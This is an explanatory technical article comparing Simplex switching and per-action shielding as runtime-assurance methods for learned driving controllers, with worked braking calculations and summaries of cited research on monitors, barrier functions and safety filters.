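# Simplex switching and per-action shielding for learned driving controllers

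## What do the two designs do when a learned driver proposes a dangerous action?

Simplex switching and per-action shielding both keep a car safe by putting a checked mechanism between it and a learned driver that nobody has fully verified. The learned driver is software, usually a neural network, that acquired its driving behaviour through machine learning rather than from rules written by an engineer. In a Simplex design, a monitor watches for danger and, when it detects some, gives full control of the car to a simple, verified baseline controller. A per-action shield keeps the learned driver in charge and replaces or adjusts only its unsafe commands. Both designs belong to a wider family of methods, usually called runtime assurance, that check a controller while it runs and override it if necessary.

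### The control loop

Any driving controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the car's state (speed, position, distance to the obstacle ahead), the controller uses the state to choose a command such as an acceleration or a steering angle, and the car carries out the command for a fraction of a second before the loop repeats. Runtime assurance adds one step between the controller and the car. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the field, describes this step as a function that takes the state and the desired command and returns the command that the car receives. The function should first keep the state within the safety limits and, subject to that, return a command as close as possible to the desired one. It doesn't depend on how the learned driver works internally, so any guarantee it provides holds for any learned driver.

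The alternative would be to prove, before the car goes on the road, that the learned driver never issues a dangerous command. Researchers have made some progress in verifying neural-network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that such systems are often too complex and changeable for a rigorous guarantee. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe several ways for a network to fail. It can encounter an object that was missing from its training data. A small malicious change to the input, invisible to a person, can make it produce a wrong output with very high confidence. Graphics processors run networks quickly on average but add highly variable delays, so a correct command can arrive too late, a failure that a proof about the network alone would not cover. Nesti and colleagues therefore treat neural networks as untrustworthy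 by definition and build safeguards around them. They run the network in one partition of a chip, and the monitor and baseline controller in another, isolated one.

Hobbs and colleagues also argue that a safety mechanism is easier to verify because it does not have to handle most of the learned driver's objectives, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they retrain or replace the driver. The researchers do not offer runtime assurance as a substitute for some initial confidence in the learned driver.

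### "Not yet crashed" and "still able to stop"

Both designs need a definition of danger that covers more than violations of a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it has violated no safety limit, but no command can now prevent the crash. A mechanism that waited for a violation would act too late.

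Control theorists therefore work with two sets of states. The larger contains every state in which the car has not yet broken a safety limit. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022) call this the allowable set in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*. The smaller, the safe set, contains only states from which the car can stay within the limits indefinitely. In a design with a baseline controller, the relevant safe set is the recoverable set, which contains the states from which that controller can guarantee the car's safety. If the car is in this set and the baseline controller drives, the car stays in it. So if a mechanism never lets the learned driver take the car out of the recoverable set, the baseline controller can always take over and keep the car safe.

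A recoverable set depends on the baseline controller, the car and the assumed road. A baseline controller that brakes hard has a larger recoverable set than one that brakes gently, and being able to steer around the obstacle might enlarge the set further. The largest possible recoverable set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel, contains every state from which some controller could keep the car safe within its physical limits.

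### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in a straight line towards a stationary obstacle. The learned driver proposes an acceleration of +2 m/s². Each command lasts 0.1 s, after which the learned driver proposes another. The only thing the baseline controller does is brake at 6 m/s². The safety calculation assumes only 4 m/s² of braking, because the road may be poor.

A car braking at a constant rate *b* from speed *v* stops in *v*/*b* seconds. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*b*) metres. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it is recoverable when the gap to the obstacle is at least *v*²/8 metres, which is 50 m at 20 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same curve for their car and wall with a maximum deceleration of one unit, so the highest safe speed at distance *d* is √(2*d*).

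On a good road, at the full 6 m/s², the car would stop in 33.3 m. The other 16.7 m allow for not knowing the road surface, and they cause interventions at gaps where none would be needed on a dry road. The example leaves out other factors, including sensor error, the delay before the brakes take effect, and any margin between the stopped car and the obstacle.

Suppose the gap is 52 m, so the car is recoverable with 2 m to spare. If it accelerates at the proposed 2 m/s² for 0.1 s, it covers 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s. The gap is then 49.99 m, but the car needs 51.0 m to remain recoverable. A mechanism that tests the proposed command this way rejects it under either design.

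Under Simplex switching, the monitor switches to the baseline controller, which brakes the car at 6 m/s². The car keeps braking in each following tenth of a second, whatever the learned driver proposes, until the conditions for returning control are met. If they are never met, a car on a good road stops with almost 19 m to spare.

A shield that changes the command as little as possible cuts the acceleration to zero. The car holds its speed, covers 2 m and reaches a gap of exactly 50 m, with the learned driver still in control. If the learned driver proposes +2 m/s² again, there is no spare distance left, and the highest command the shield can pass is −4 m/s². The shield's first intervention is therefore much milder than Simplex's, but its second may not be. If the learned driver keeps proposing to accelerate, the shield brakes the car all the way to the obstacle. A learned driver that slows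 down sensibly as the gap shrinks may never trigger the shield again.

### Simplex began with factory upgrades

The Simplex architecture was originally meant to let factories and defence systems change their control software without stopping, and it did not involve machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) explain the need for it with an anecdote in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. A research department had improved a production process and demonstrated the improvement in a pilot plant. The line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had taken the whole process down.

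If three redundant computers vote and only one has new software, the two old ones outvote it and the improvement has no effect; if two have new software with a bug in it, the system fails. Sha and colleagues avoided this by no longer requiring redundant controllers to agree. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both satisfy the same requirements on the physical system. A trusted controller can then stand by while a new one runs, and take over if the new one leads the system out of its permitted states. They demonstrated this on a computer-controlled inverted pendulum by inviting audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if their changes contained bugs. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the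 architecture to vapour deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and gave the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777 has a sophisticated flight controller written specially for it and a second one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The first controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second can stabilise. Nesti and colleagues built a similar system for a small rover and a pendulum, with a neural network in place of the sophisticated controller.

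In a Simplex design, a human can take the place of the learned driver. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell into a dive. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which Hobbs and colleagues class as a Simplex design, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Shields came from logic, safety filters from control theory

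Shields developed separately, from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a formal statement of what it must guarantee. Roderick Bloem and others proposed attaching such a program to a running system to enforce safety properties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Because trial and error can cause collisions, the paper's shield operates during training as well as afterwards.

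The construction treats safety as a game. At each turn the environment moves and the system responds, and the system loses if play reaches an unsafe state. Using a simplified model of the surroundings, an algorithm computes in advance the states from which the system can always avoid losing. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the need to plan ahead with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anyone could detect an abnormal condition such as falling. The winning states correspond to the safe set in control theory, though the mathematics differs. The model must also be conservative, because the guarantee does not cover anything the real environment can do that the model omits.

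A shield can be placed before the learned driver, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, so the driver never proposes an unsafe one. It can also be placed after the learned driver, where it corrects an action if and only if the action is unsafe. This second arrangement is the one comparable to Simplex. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it for deep neural networks, with a shield that may override the network's output with an alternative such as "turn right".

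Turning right is one item on a finite list of actions, but commands like braking force vary continuously. For these, control theorists developed a similar mechanism called the safety filter. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command nearest to the desired one that satisfies a safety limit. The limit usually comes from a control barrier function, a function of the car's state that is non-negative on a safe set. Commands that satisfy the limit keep the car inside that set. Ravaioli and colleagues, who programmed Simplex and this kind of filter in one software library, point out that their Simplex filter needs a baseline controller, whereas the optimising filter doesn't if engineers can write down the safe set in advance.

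### The names overlap

The terminology is not settled. Hobbs and colleagues note that in safe reinforcement learning, "shield" is a common word for any runtime assurance mechanism used during training, which could include a Simplex switch. They use "safety filtering" for the whole family, including Simplex.

Checking every action does not distinguish shields from Simplex either. In Sha's account of Simplex, the monitor already checks the state a command would lead to, rejects the command if it might cause instability, and otherwise allows it. The Simplex filter in Ravaioli and colleagues' library also predicts the next state under each proposed command, then passes on either that command or the baseline controller's.

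It is more useful to distinguish the two designs by what happens after an alarm. Under Simplex switching, the baseline controller drives the car, and the learned driver's proposals have no effect until a return rule gives it back control. A per-action shield doesn't hand over control. It applies the same test to the learned driver's next proposal and sends it to the car unchanged if it passes. The difference can be small. If a Simplex design tests every command and returns control the moment the alarm clears, the baseline controller may drive for only a tenth of a second at a time. In the braking example, such a design would behave much like a shield whose only available correction is to brake at 6 m/s².

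## How does a monitor decide that it must switch?

A Simplex monitor transfers control from the learned driver to the baseline controller when the learned driver's next command would take the car out of the recoverable set. This transfer is called the forward switch. Hobbs and colleagues write the test as a short algorithm. The monitor uses a model of the car, *F*, to compute the candidate state *x*′ = *F*(*x*, *u*), which is the state the car would reach one control period later if it started in the current state *x* and received the proposed command *u*. If *x*′ is in the recoverable set, the car receives *u*. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over immediately, while the car is still in a recoverable state.

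The monitor only needs to check one period ahead, provided the model is right. If a command passes the test, the car will still be in the recoverable set after carrying it out. If the command fails, the baseline controller takes over and keeps the car in that set. The same holds in every later period, so a car that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it.

A test of the end state alone could miss a violation that begins and ends between two checks. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the forward switch to cover the whole period. The monitor must switch if the command could lead to an unsafe state at any moment during the period, or to an unrecoverable state at its end. This definition does not limit unnecessary switching, so a monitor that switched in every period would satisfy it, and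 the learned driver would never drive. The hard part is designing a monitor that switches as late as safety permits.

### The trigger in the braking example

Take the car from the braking example again, at speed *v* and distance *d* from a stationary obstacle. Under a proposed acceleration *a*, held for a period *T*, it covers *vT* + ½*aT*² and reaches speed *v* + *aT*. It then needs (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) to stop, where *b* is the assumed braking. The monitor passes the command only if

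*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

For the earlier command of +2 m/s² at 20 m/s, the right-hand side is the 2.01 m the car covers plus the 51.0 m it then needs to stop. The monitor therefore switches when the gap is below about 53.0 m.

That threshold applies only to this command. The threshold is 52.0 m if the learned driver proposes to hold its speed and 50.0 m if it proposes to brake at 4 m/s². A learned driver that is already slowing down can come three metres closer than one that is accelerating.

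The margin at the moment of switching can be very small. The monitor allows the +2 m/s² command at a gap of 53.1 m, and a tenth of a second later the gap is 51.09 m. If the learned driver proposes to accelerate again, the monitor switches, and the gap is then less than 10 cm longer than the baseline controller needs on a poor road.

### Regions computed in advance

The stopping-distance formula gives this car's recoverable set directly. Most systems are harder because they have more variables and a baseline controller that does more than brake. Engineers can then describe the set explicitly or implicitly. An explicit description is a function *h* of the state that is non-negative on a region known to be recoverable, so the monitor only has to evaluate *h*. An implicit description consists of the baseline controller and a model of the car, which the monitor uses to simulate what would happen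 from a given state and determine whether that state is recoverable. Ravaioli and colleagues note that engineers can calculate an explicit set entirely offline, but the monitor must do the computation for an implicit one at each state it meets.

The classic way to define a recoverable set explicitly is with a Lyapunov function, a function *V* of the state that is zero at a resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreasing while the baseline controller drives. Since *V* can only fall, it stays below any value it starts below. If every state with *V* below a chosen value also satisfies the safety limits, those states form a recoverable set. When *V* is quadratic, the set is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if the state has more than two variables.

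Hobbs and colleagues work through a case with two variables, a position *x*₁ and a speed *x*₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. One could read them as a car's scaled distance from the centre of its lane and its sideways speed. The baseline controller applies the acceleration −*x*₁ − *x*₂, which pulls the car back to the centre and damps its motion. The Lyapunov function is

*V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂².

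The derivative of *V* along the car's motion is −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is negative except when the car is at rest in the centre. The ellipse *V* ≤ 1 extends to about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in speed, so it fits inside the limits. The monitor computes *V* as the sum of three terms and compares it with 1.

This test takes little computation, but it is conservative. A car at position 0.95 with no sideways speed has a *V* of 1.08, so the monitor would count it as unrecoverable, even though the baseline controller would bring it back to the centre with a sideways speed that never exceeds about 0.52. The ellipse leaves out such states because of its shape. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the share of recoverable states left out can be much larger in complex systems with many variables, where the methods for finding sets like this ellipse also scale badly.

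### A barrier certificate and a Taylor expansion

Damare and colleagues start from an ellipse of this kind and use an optimisation program to enlarge it. The boundary can take other shapes as long as the program can prove that the baseline controller keeps the system inside. The result is a barrier certificate, a function *h* that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall through zero while the baseline controller drives. Its rate of change must satisfy d*h*/d*t* + σ(*h*) ≥ 0, where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0, so *h* cannot decrease at the boundary, where it is zero.

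Their design, BC-Simplex, derives the forward switch from *h* without simulating anything at run time. It predicts the value of *h* one control period *η* ahead with a Taylor expansion, which uses the current value and its rates of change under the proposed command:

*ĥ* = *h* + *ηh*′ + ½*η*²*h*″ + …

The expansion stops after a few terms, so the prediction has an error. Damare and colleagues compute an upper bound *λ* on that error in advance, and the monitor switches if *ĥ* − *λ* ≤ 0. The bound holds only within the range of states for which they computed it, so the monitor also switches if any variable could leave that range within one period.

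In the braking example, the distance to spare is *h* = *d* − *v*²/8. At 20 m/s under an acceleration of +2 m/s², *h* falls at 30 m/s, its second derivative is −3 m/s², and all further derivatives are zero. The expansion gives *ĥ* = *h* − 3.0 − 0.015. The monitor therefore switches when the car has less than 3.015 m to spare, which at this speed means a gap of 53.0 m, the same threshold as before. Two terms are exact here, so *λ* is zero. In a system where they are not exact, *λ* adds to the margin.

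Damare and colleagues tested BC-Simplex on a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The monitor had to keep a voltage within 3% of its reference. Its certificates were polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms, depending on the equipment connected. To see how early the monitor switched, the researchers attached a controller that drove the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage crossed the limit after 130.2. The monitor therefore switched only about three steps early, at 3.2 milliseconds per step. Part of that margin may have been unavoidable, since recovery can become impossible before the voltage reaches the limit. However, the test covered only one steady kind of failure, and the researchers leave noise and other uncertainty in the system to future work.

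### Simulation, offline and on the road

Without a formula for the recoverable set, engineers can run the baseline controller from many starting states and record what happens. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues did this in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement. They simulated 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. They kept a region of starting positions and headings from which the baseline controller always converged on the path, deviating by at most 0.681 m.

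The robot moves at most 0.05 m in a control period, so Jäger and colleagues cut the limit to 0.631 m and had the monitor check the current state instead of predicting the next one. This saves a calculation, but the monitor must then allow for the worst possible command, whatever the actual command is. A car with such a monitor would switch at 53.0 m even if the learned driver were already braking.

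When a poorly trained network replaced the learned driver on a simulated square track, the robot's deviation reached 0.936 m. This was within the 1 m limit, but the margin had shrunk from 32 cm to 6 cm. The random paths used in more than a million earlier simulations had not included turns as sharp as the track's corners, though any delivery route contains such turns. That is a serious weakness in a method that relies on coverage rather than proof.

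Simulating at run time avoids the need to cover every case in advance. Hobbs and colleagues' second algorithm predicts the candidate state, as before, and then simulates the baseline controller from there for a fixed number of steps. The command passes if every simulated state is within the safety limits and the last one lies in a backup set, a small set of states in which the system is known to stay safe indefinitely. For a car, the obvious backup set is the states in which it is stopped in a safe place.

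In the braking example, the car needs 5.05 s to stop from 20.2 m/s. With steps of 0.1 s, the monitor must simulate 51 steps of braking within each 0.1 s. If it had time for only 30, it could confirm a stop from at most 12 m/s and would reject every faster state, however long the gap. A larger backup set shortens the simulation. In the lane example, the ellipse can serve as such a set. The baseline controller brings the state from position 0.95 into the ellipse within half a unit of time, so the monitor can accept that starting state after a short simulation even though it lies outside the ellipse.

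Run-time simulation is also easier to adapt to changing conditions. If the road turns wet, engineers can update the braking figure in the model without computing a new recoverable set. Because the monitor checks each manoeuvre before relying on it, nobody has to prove in advance that the baseline controller always works. The Black-Box Simplex design uses this idea. However, errors in the model grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre. A simulation that samples the path at intervals can also miss a violation between two samples, a problem that engineers can address with finer steps or a margin around the limits.

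Hobbs and colleagues simulated both the explicit and implicit versions on their car and wall example, with the learned driver commanding full acceleration throughout. The two versions behaved almost identically. For a simple system, then, the choice between them depends mostly on where engineers prefer to do the work.

### Reachable sets as a trigger

Simulating a single path assumes that the monitor has exact values for the car's speed, tyre grip and everything else. Reachability analysis instead computes a set of states large enough to contain every path that the uncertainties allow. If the car's true braking could be anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s², then from 20.2 m/s it could stop anywhere between 34.0 and 51.0 m ahead, and the monitor passes the command only if that whole range is clear. The 51.0 m end gives the same 53.0 m threshold as before. This is simple with one uncertain number,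 but with several, in a car that also steers, the exact set is usually impossible to compute, so the monitor has to enclose it in a simpler shape.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) uses boxes to monitor a racing car one tenth of normal size. The monitor assumes that the proposed command stays fixed for 1.0 s and computes a chain of boxes that covers every state the car could pass through in that time. It also computes boxes for the other cars, assuming that they keep their speed and direction. The monitor switches if the car's boxes touch an obstacle, the edge of the track or another car's boxes.

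The calculation has 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period. It begins with ten steps of 0.1 s and then repeats with steps half as long, which doubles the number of boxes and makes them fit more closely. Before each repetition, the program estimates whether it can finish in the time left, and if it can't, it uses the last complete result. The boxes always contain the true set, so if they touch nothing, the command is safe for that second as long as the assumptions hold. If they do touch something, it may be only because they are larger than the true set, so more computing time reduces false alarms.

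Unlike the forward switch, this trigger checks only whether the proposed command, if held for a second, would lead to a collision, not whether the baseline controller could still recover afterwards. It can switch too early in a bend, where the learned driver may turn the wheel a moment later. It can also switch too late. A full-sized car at 20 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s², covers 21 m in a second, so a one-second monitor would raise no alarm until an obstacle was 21 m away, but the car needs 33 m to stop even on a good road. To switch at 53.0 m, the monitor would need a horizon of about 2.4 s. Musau and colleagues chose 1.0 s after measuring how long their model car took to stop at speeds below 1.5 m/s, so the horizon is reasonable for that car. But their baseline controller, a program that steers towards the widest gap, was unverified, so they could not guarantee recovery even when the monitor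 switched in time.

Reachable sets can support the full guarantee if the monitor computes them for the right manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that computes them under the baseline controller, from the candidate state to the backup set. Damare and colleagues describe an earlier design that computes the states reachable within one control period and checks that they all lie inside a barrier certificate's region. They consider that their own polynomial takes much less computation to evaluate, which is plausible from the form of the two calculations, but they don't report timings.

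### What a late or early trigger costs

If an engineer leaves out the look-ahead, the monitor checks only whether the car is recoverable now. At 20 m/s with a gap of just over 50 m, the car passes the check, and the learned driver accelerates for another tenth of a second. The gap is then 48.0 m, but the car needs 51.0 m to stop on a poor road. The baseline controller brakes as hard as it can and still hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h. On a good road the car stops with 14 m to spare, so tests in dry weather would not reveal the mistake.

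Triggering early is safe in this narrow sense, but it reduces performance. On Jäger and colleagues' square track, the properly trained network averaged 0.730 m/s on its own and strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. With the monitor and baseline controller in place, the maximum deviation fell to 0.708 m and the average speed to 0.492 m/s, practically the same as the baseline controller's 0.490 m/s alone. Some of the interventions were necessary, but Jäger and colleagues attribute much of the lost speed to the conservative region and a cautious rule for returning control. On a gently curving track, the network lost almost no speed.

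Unnecessary interventions can also lead people to switch the mechanism off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up by the F-16's ground-collision system would probably be enough to make pilots turn it off. In a 1995 study of what pilots would accept, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers then counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. By the same measure, the monitor in the braking example switches about one second before the last possible moment on a good road. A similar study with cars could show whether passengers would find that early or late.

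### How error and delay move the threshold

The 53.0 m threshold leaves nothing for faulty measurements or slow brakes. An engineer who wants to allow for them has to raise it, and the same formula shows by how much:

| Allowance, each taken alone | Gap at which the monitor switches |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0 m |
| Measured gap up to 1 m too long | 54.0 m |
| Measured speed up to 0.5 m/s too low | 55.6 m |
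| Brakes take 0.3 s to act, at constant speed | 59.1 m |
| Braking of only 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 70.0 m |

In this example, uncertainty about the road matters far more than sensor errors, so a reliable estimate of grip would save more distance than a better speedometer.

The effect of a delay depends on where it occurs as well as how long it lasts. In Damare and colleagues' microgrid, the neural network ran on a distant computer and its commands arrived one control period late, but the monitor ran beside the simulated plant and could test each late command against the current state. A delay before the check, like this one, makes the learned driver's commands worse without weakening the check. A delay after the check, such as in the brakes, uses up distance that the check treated as available. A slow monitor has the same effect. Musau and colleagues ran theirs on ordinary Linux, which does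 not guarantee that a task finishes on time, and accepted an occasional missed deadline in exchange for tighter boxes.

### Monitors of unfamiliar input and low confidence

A monitor can also watch the learned driver instead of the car. It might raise an alarm when the camera image looks unlike anything in the training data, or when the network assigns a low probability to its answer. Neither alarm has a fixed relation to stopping distance. An odd-looking object might set off an alarm at 200 m, when there is no need to act, or at 40 m, when a car at 20 m/s can no longer stop on a poor road. The low-probability alarm also misses any wrong answer to which the network assigns a high probability.

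Statistical shortcuts have a similar weakness even when they concern the car's physical state. Musau and colleagues cite earlier work that trained simple machine-learning models to approximate reachable sets. This made the calculation about ten thousand times faster, but the resulting guarantees were only statistical.

A monitor of physical state does not need to identify why the learned driver has failed. Damare and colleagues used an attack algorithm to search 100,000 starting states of their microgrid for ones from which the neural network, on its own, would drive the voltage out of bounds. They found between five and eight for each set of equipment, and BC-Simplex prevented the violation in every case by checking the effect of the network's command.

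But the monitor must have the physical state right. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the calculated gap is wrong and the proof no longer applies to the real road. An alarm for unfamiliar or missing input can help, and Hobbs and colleagues describe designs with a separate failure monitor that checks for stale or unreliable sensor signals. Engineers can add such alarms without losing the guarantee that Damare and colleagues prove, because it holds for any condition that triggers whenever theirs does, even if it also triggers at other times. The monitor can therefore switch when either the physical test or a test for unfamiliar images triggers, and the only loss is that the learned driver is in control less of the time. Replacing the physical test with the image test would give up the guarantee.

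## How does a shield correct a single action?

When a Simplex monitor rejects a command, it can use the one that the baseline controller supplies in every control period. A per-action shield has to find a replacement for each command it rejects, and may have to do so again a tenth of a second later. How it finds one depends mainly on whether the learned driver chooses from a list of actions or sets a continuous quantity such as braking force.

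### Discrete shields

For a list of actions, Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as G ("at every step from now on") and X ("at the next step"). Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and a valve that opens or closes must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The part of the rule about closing reads

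G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

Rules about the order and duration of actions are awkward to write as limits on the current state alone. For example, a rule might say that if a valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

An algorithm turns the rule into an automaton, a finite set of states and transitions that tracks, for example, how long the valve has been open. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes what the environment can do. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. Together the automata form a game with 602 states. The algorithm discards the states that break the rule, then those from which the environment can force the game into a discarded state, and repeats this second step until there are no more to discard. The remaining states are the winning ones, and the shield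 permits an action only if it leads to one of them whatever the environment does next. It therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres.

A shield placed after the learned driver also has to choose a replacement for each action it rejects. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance, which need not resemble the rejected one. Suppose the learned driver in the braking example can choose only +2, 0, −2, −4 or −6 m/s². At 20 m/s and a gap of 51 m, the stopping-distance test rules out +2 and 0. The shield might then replace +2 with −2, but the construction also allows −6. The learned driver can avoid an arbitrary replacement by submitting a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. With the ranking +2, 0, −2, the car brakes at 2 m/s².

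*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) starts with a shield that lists the permitted actions and uses it to build one that corrects a single action. The resulting shield outputs the proposed action if it is on the list, and otherwise outputs another action from the list. The method is meant for environments that nobody has modelled, so it infers the automaton while the system runs. The shield can be no more reliable than the automaton inferred so far.

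If the shield replaces actions during training, engineers must also decide whether to penalise the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If they credit it, the trained driver may still propose unsafe actions, since it was never penalised for them. Penalising the action does not guarantee that the driver will stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay in place after training in both cases.

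They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could turn that action into a violation. This guarantee is relative to the abstraction, so a shield built on a coarse one can still block many safe actions. If the braking example used cells of 5 m and 2 m/s, a car at 51 m and 20 m/s would share a cell with one at 50 m and almost 22 m/s, which needs 60.5 m to stop. The shield would have to treat the whole cell as unsafe and intervene much earlier. Halving the cell size in both dimensions reduces unnecessary interventions but quadruples the number of cells, and each additional variable multiplies that number again.

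### The nearest command that satisfies a barrier condition

Hobbs and colleagues give the standard form of the optimisation that a safety filter solves for continuous commands. It is a quadratic program, which has a squared distance to minimise and linear conditions to satisfy:

minimise ‖*u* − *û*‖² over all *u* in *U*,

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

Here *û* is the learned driver's command, *U* is the set of commands the car can carry out, and *h* is the control barrier function. The state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f*(*x*) is the rate without a command and *g*(*x*)*u* is the command's contribution. The product of this rate with the gradient ∇*h* is the rate of change of *h*. The function *α* is increasing and zero at zero, like the *σ* in BC-Simplex.

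The term *α*(*h*) extends the condition from the boundary, where *h* = 0, to the whole set. A condition that applied only at the boundary would be of little practical use, because the boundary has no thickness. With *α*(*h*), *h* is allowed to fall quickly far inside the set, but the maximum rate decreases as the car approaches the boundary.

In the braking example, take *h* = *d* − *v*²/8, the distance to spare, and *α*(*h*) = *γh* with a constant *γ*. Under an acceleration *a*, *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *va*/4, so the condition becomes

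*a* ≤ −4 + 4*γh*/*v*.

With one command and one condition, the optimisation reduces to sending the car the lower of the proposed acceleration and this limit. If the command also includes steering, the shield makes the smallest change that brings the command into the permitted region, so it adjusts braking and steering in proportion to their effect on *h*. The result depends on how the engineer scales the two, because the optimisation has to compare metres per second squared with degrees of steering angle.

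The choice of *γ* determines how early and how gradually the shield acts. These are the values at 20 m/s:

| *γ* (per second) | Gap below which the shield reduces +2 m/s² | Highest acceleration allowed at 51 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 m | −3.8 m/s² |
| 2 | 65 m | −3.6 m/s² |
| 5 | 56 m | −3.0 m/s² |
| 10 | 53 m | −2.0 m/s² |

Suppose the learned driver proposes +2 m/s² throughout. With *γ* = 1, the limit falls from +2 to 0 in about 0.4 s and reaches −3 after about two seconds. With *γ* = 10, the same change takes less than 0.2 s. Passengers would probably prefer the slower change, but it starts restricting the learned driver 30 m before the car reaches the edge of the recoverable set. In Hobbs and colleagues' car-and-wall simulation, the optimising methods were likewise slightly more conservative than Simplex because of the *α* term.

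*γ* also has an upper limit, because the shield checks the condition at one instant but the command lasts for 0.1 s. With *γ* = 20, the shield would let the car hold its speed at a gap of 51 m. A tenth of a second later, the gap would be 49 m, one metre less than the car needs. For this car, *γ* should be no higher than about 10, which is one divided by the control period.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe the correction as smooth and minimally invasive, though other researchers report rapid flipping near the boundary. Wang and colleagues also compare ways of finding *h*. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, *h* is the largest safety margin that any sequence of commands could maintain from a given state. For the braking car, this is the gap left after the hardest assumed braking, which is again *d* − *v*²/8. The set where this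 function is non-negative is the viability kernel. Numerical methods can approximate it closely when the state has few variables, such as the five in the tutorial's example of a small car on a track. For systems with many variables, Wang and colleagues recommend learning *h* with neural networks. This adds a second learned component, inside the safety mechanism, that engineers would have to verify before it could support a guarantee.

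### The braking example at 51 metres

Suppose the learned driver holds 20 m/s until the gap is 51 m and then proposes +2 m/s². The distance to spare is one metre. A shield that permits any command after which the car is still recoverable solves

51 = 2 + 0.005*a* + (20 + 0.1*a*)²/8,

which gives *a* ≈ −1.99 m/s². The barrier condition with *γ* = 10 gives −2 m/s². The shield therefore changes +2 to about −2. After a tenth of a second the gap is 49.0 m and the speed 19.8 m/s, so the car has no distance to spare. From then on, as in the earlier example at 52 m, the shield answers every proposal to accelerate with −4 m/s², and the car stops at the obstacle after about five seconds. Under Simplex, braking at 6 m/s² from the start, the car would stop on a good road after 3.3 s with 17.7 m to spare.

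The shield brakes more gently, so it uses up the margin for a poor road even when the road is good. Suppose a patch of ice begins 20 m before the obstacle and allows only 3 m/s² of braking. Under the shield, the car reaches the ice at 12.6 m/s and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. Under Simplex, it reaches the ice at 5.3 m/s and stops with 15 m to spare, because it braked hard before the ice. Both guarantees assume at least 4 m/s² of braking, so neither covers this case. A lower *γ* or a larger margin could give a shield some of the same protection, and the shield would then intervene earlier.

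### Searching for an escape plan

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan, whereas a barrier function summarises the car's whole future in one number. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter looks for a sequence of *N* commands that keeps every predicted state within the safety limits, respects the actuators' limits, and leaves the car in a terminal safe set. It chooses one whose first command is as close as possible to the learned driver's, so the car receives the learned driver's command unchanged if a safe plan can start with it. The filter applies only the first command, then observes the new state and searches again.

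For the car at 51 m, the terminal set could be "stopped before the obstacle". The plan then has 51 steps, with one command of −1.99 m/s² followed by almost five seconds at −4 m/s², and the car receives the same correction as before. The run-time simulation of a Simplex monitor tests one fixed manoeuvre, whereas the filter can consider any combination of braking and steering that its model covers.

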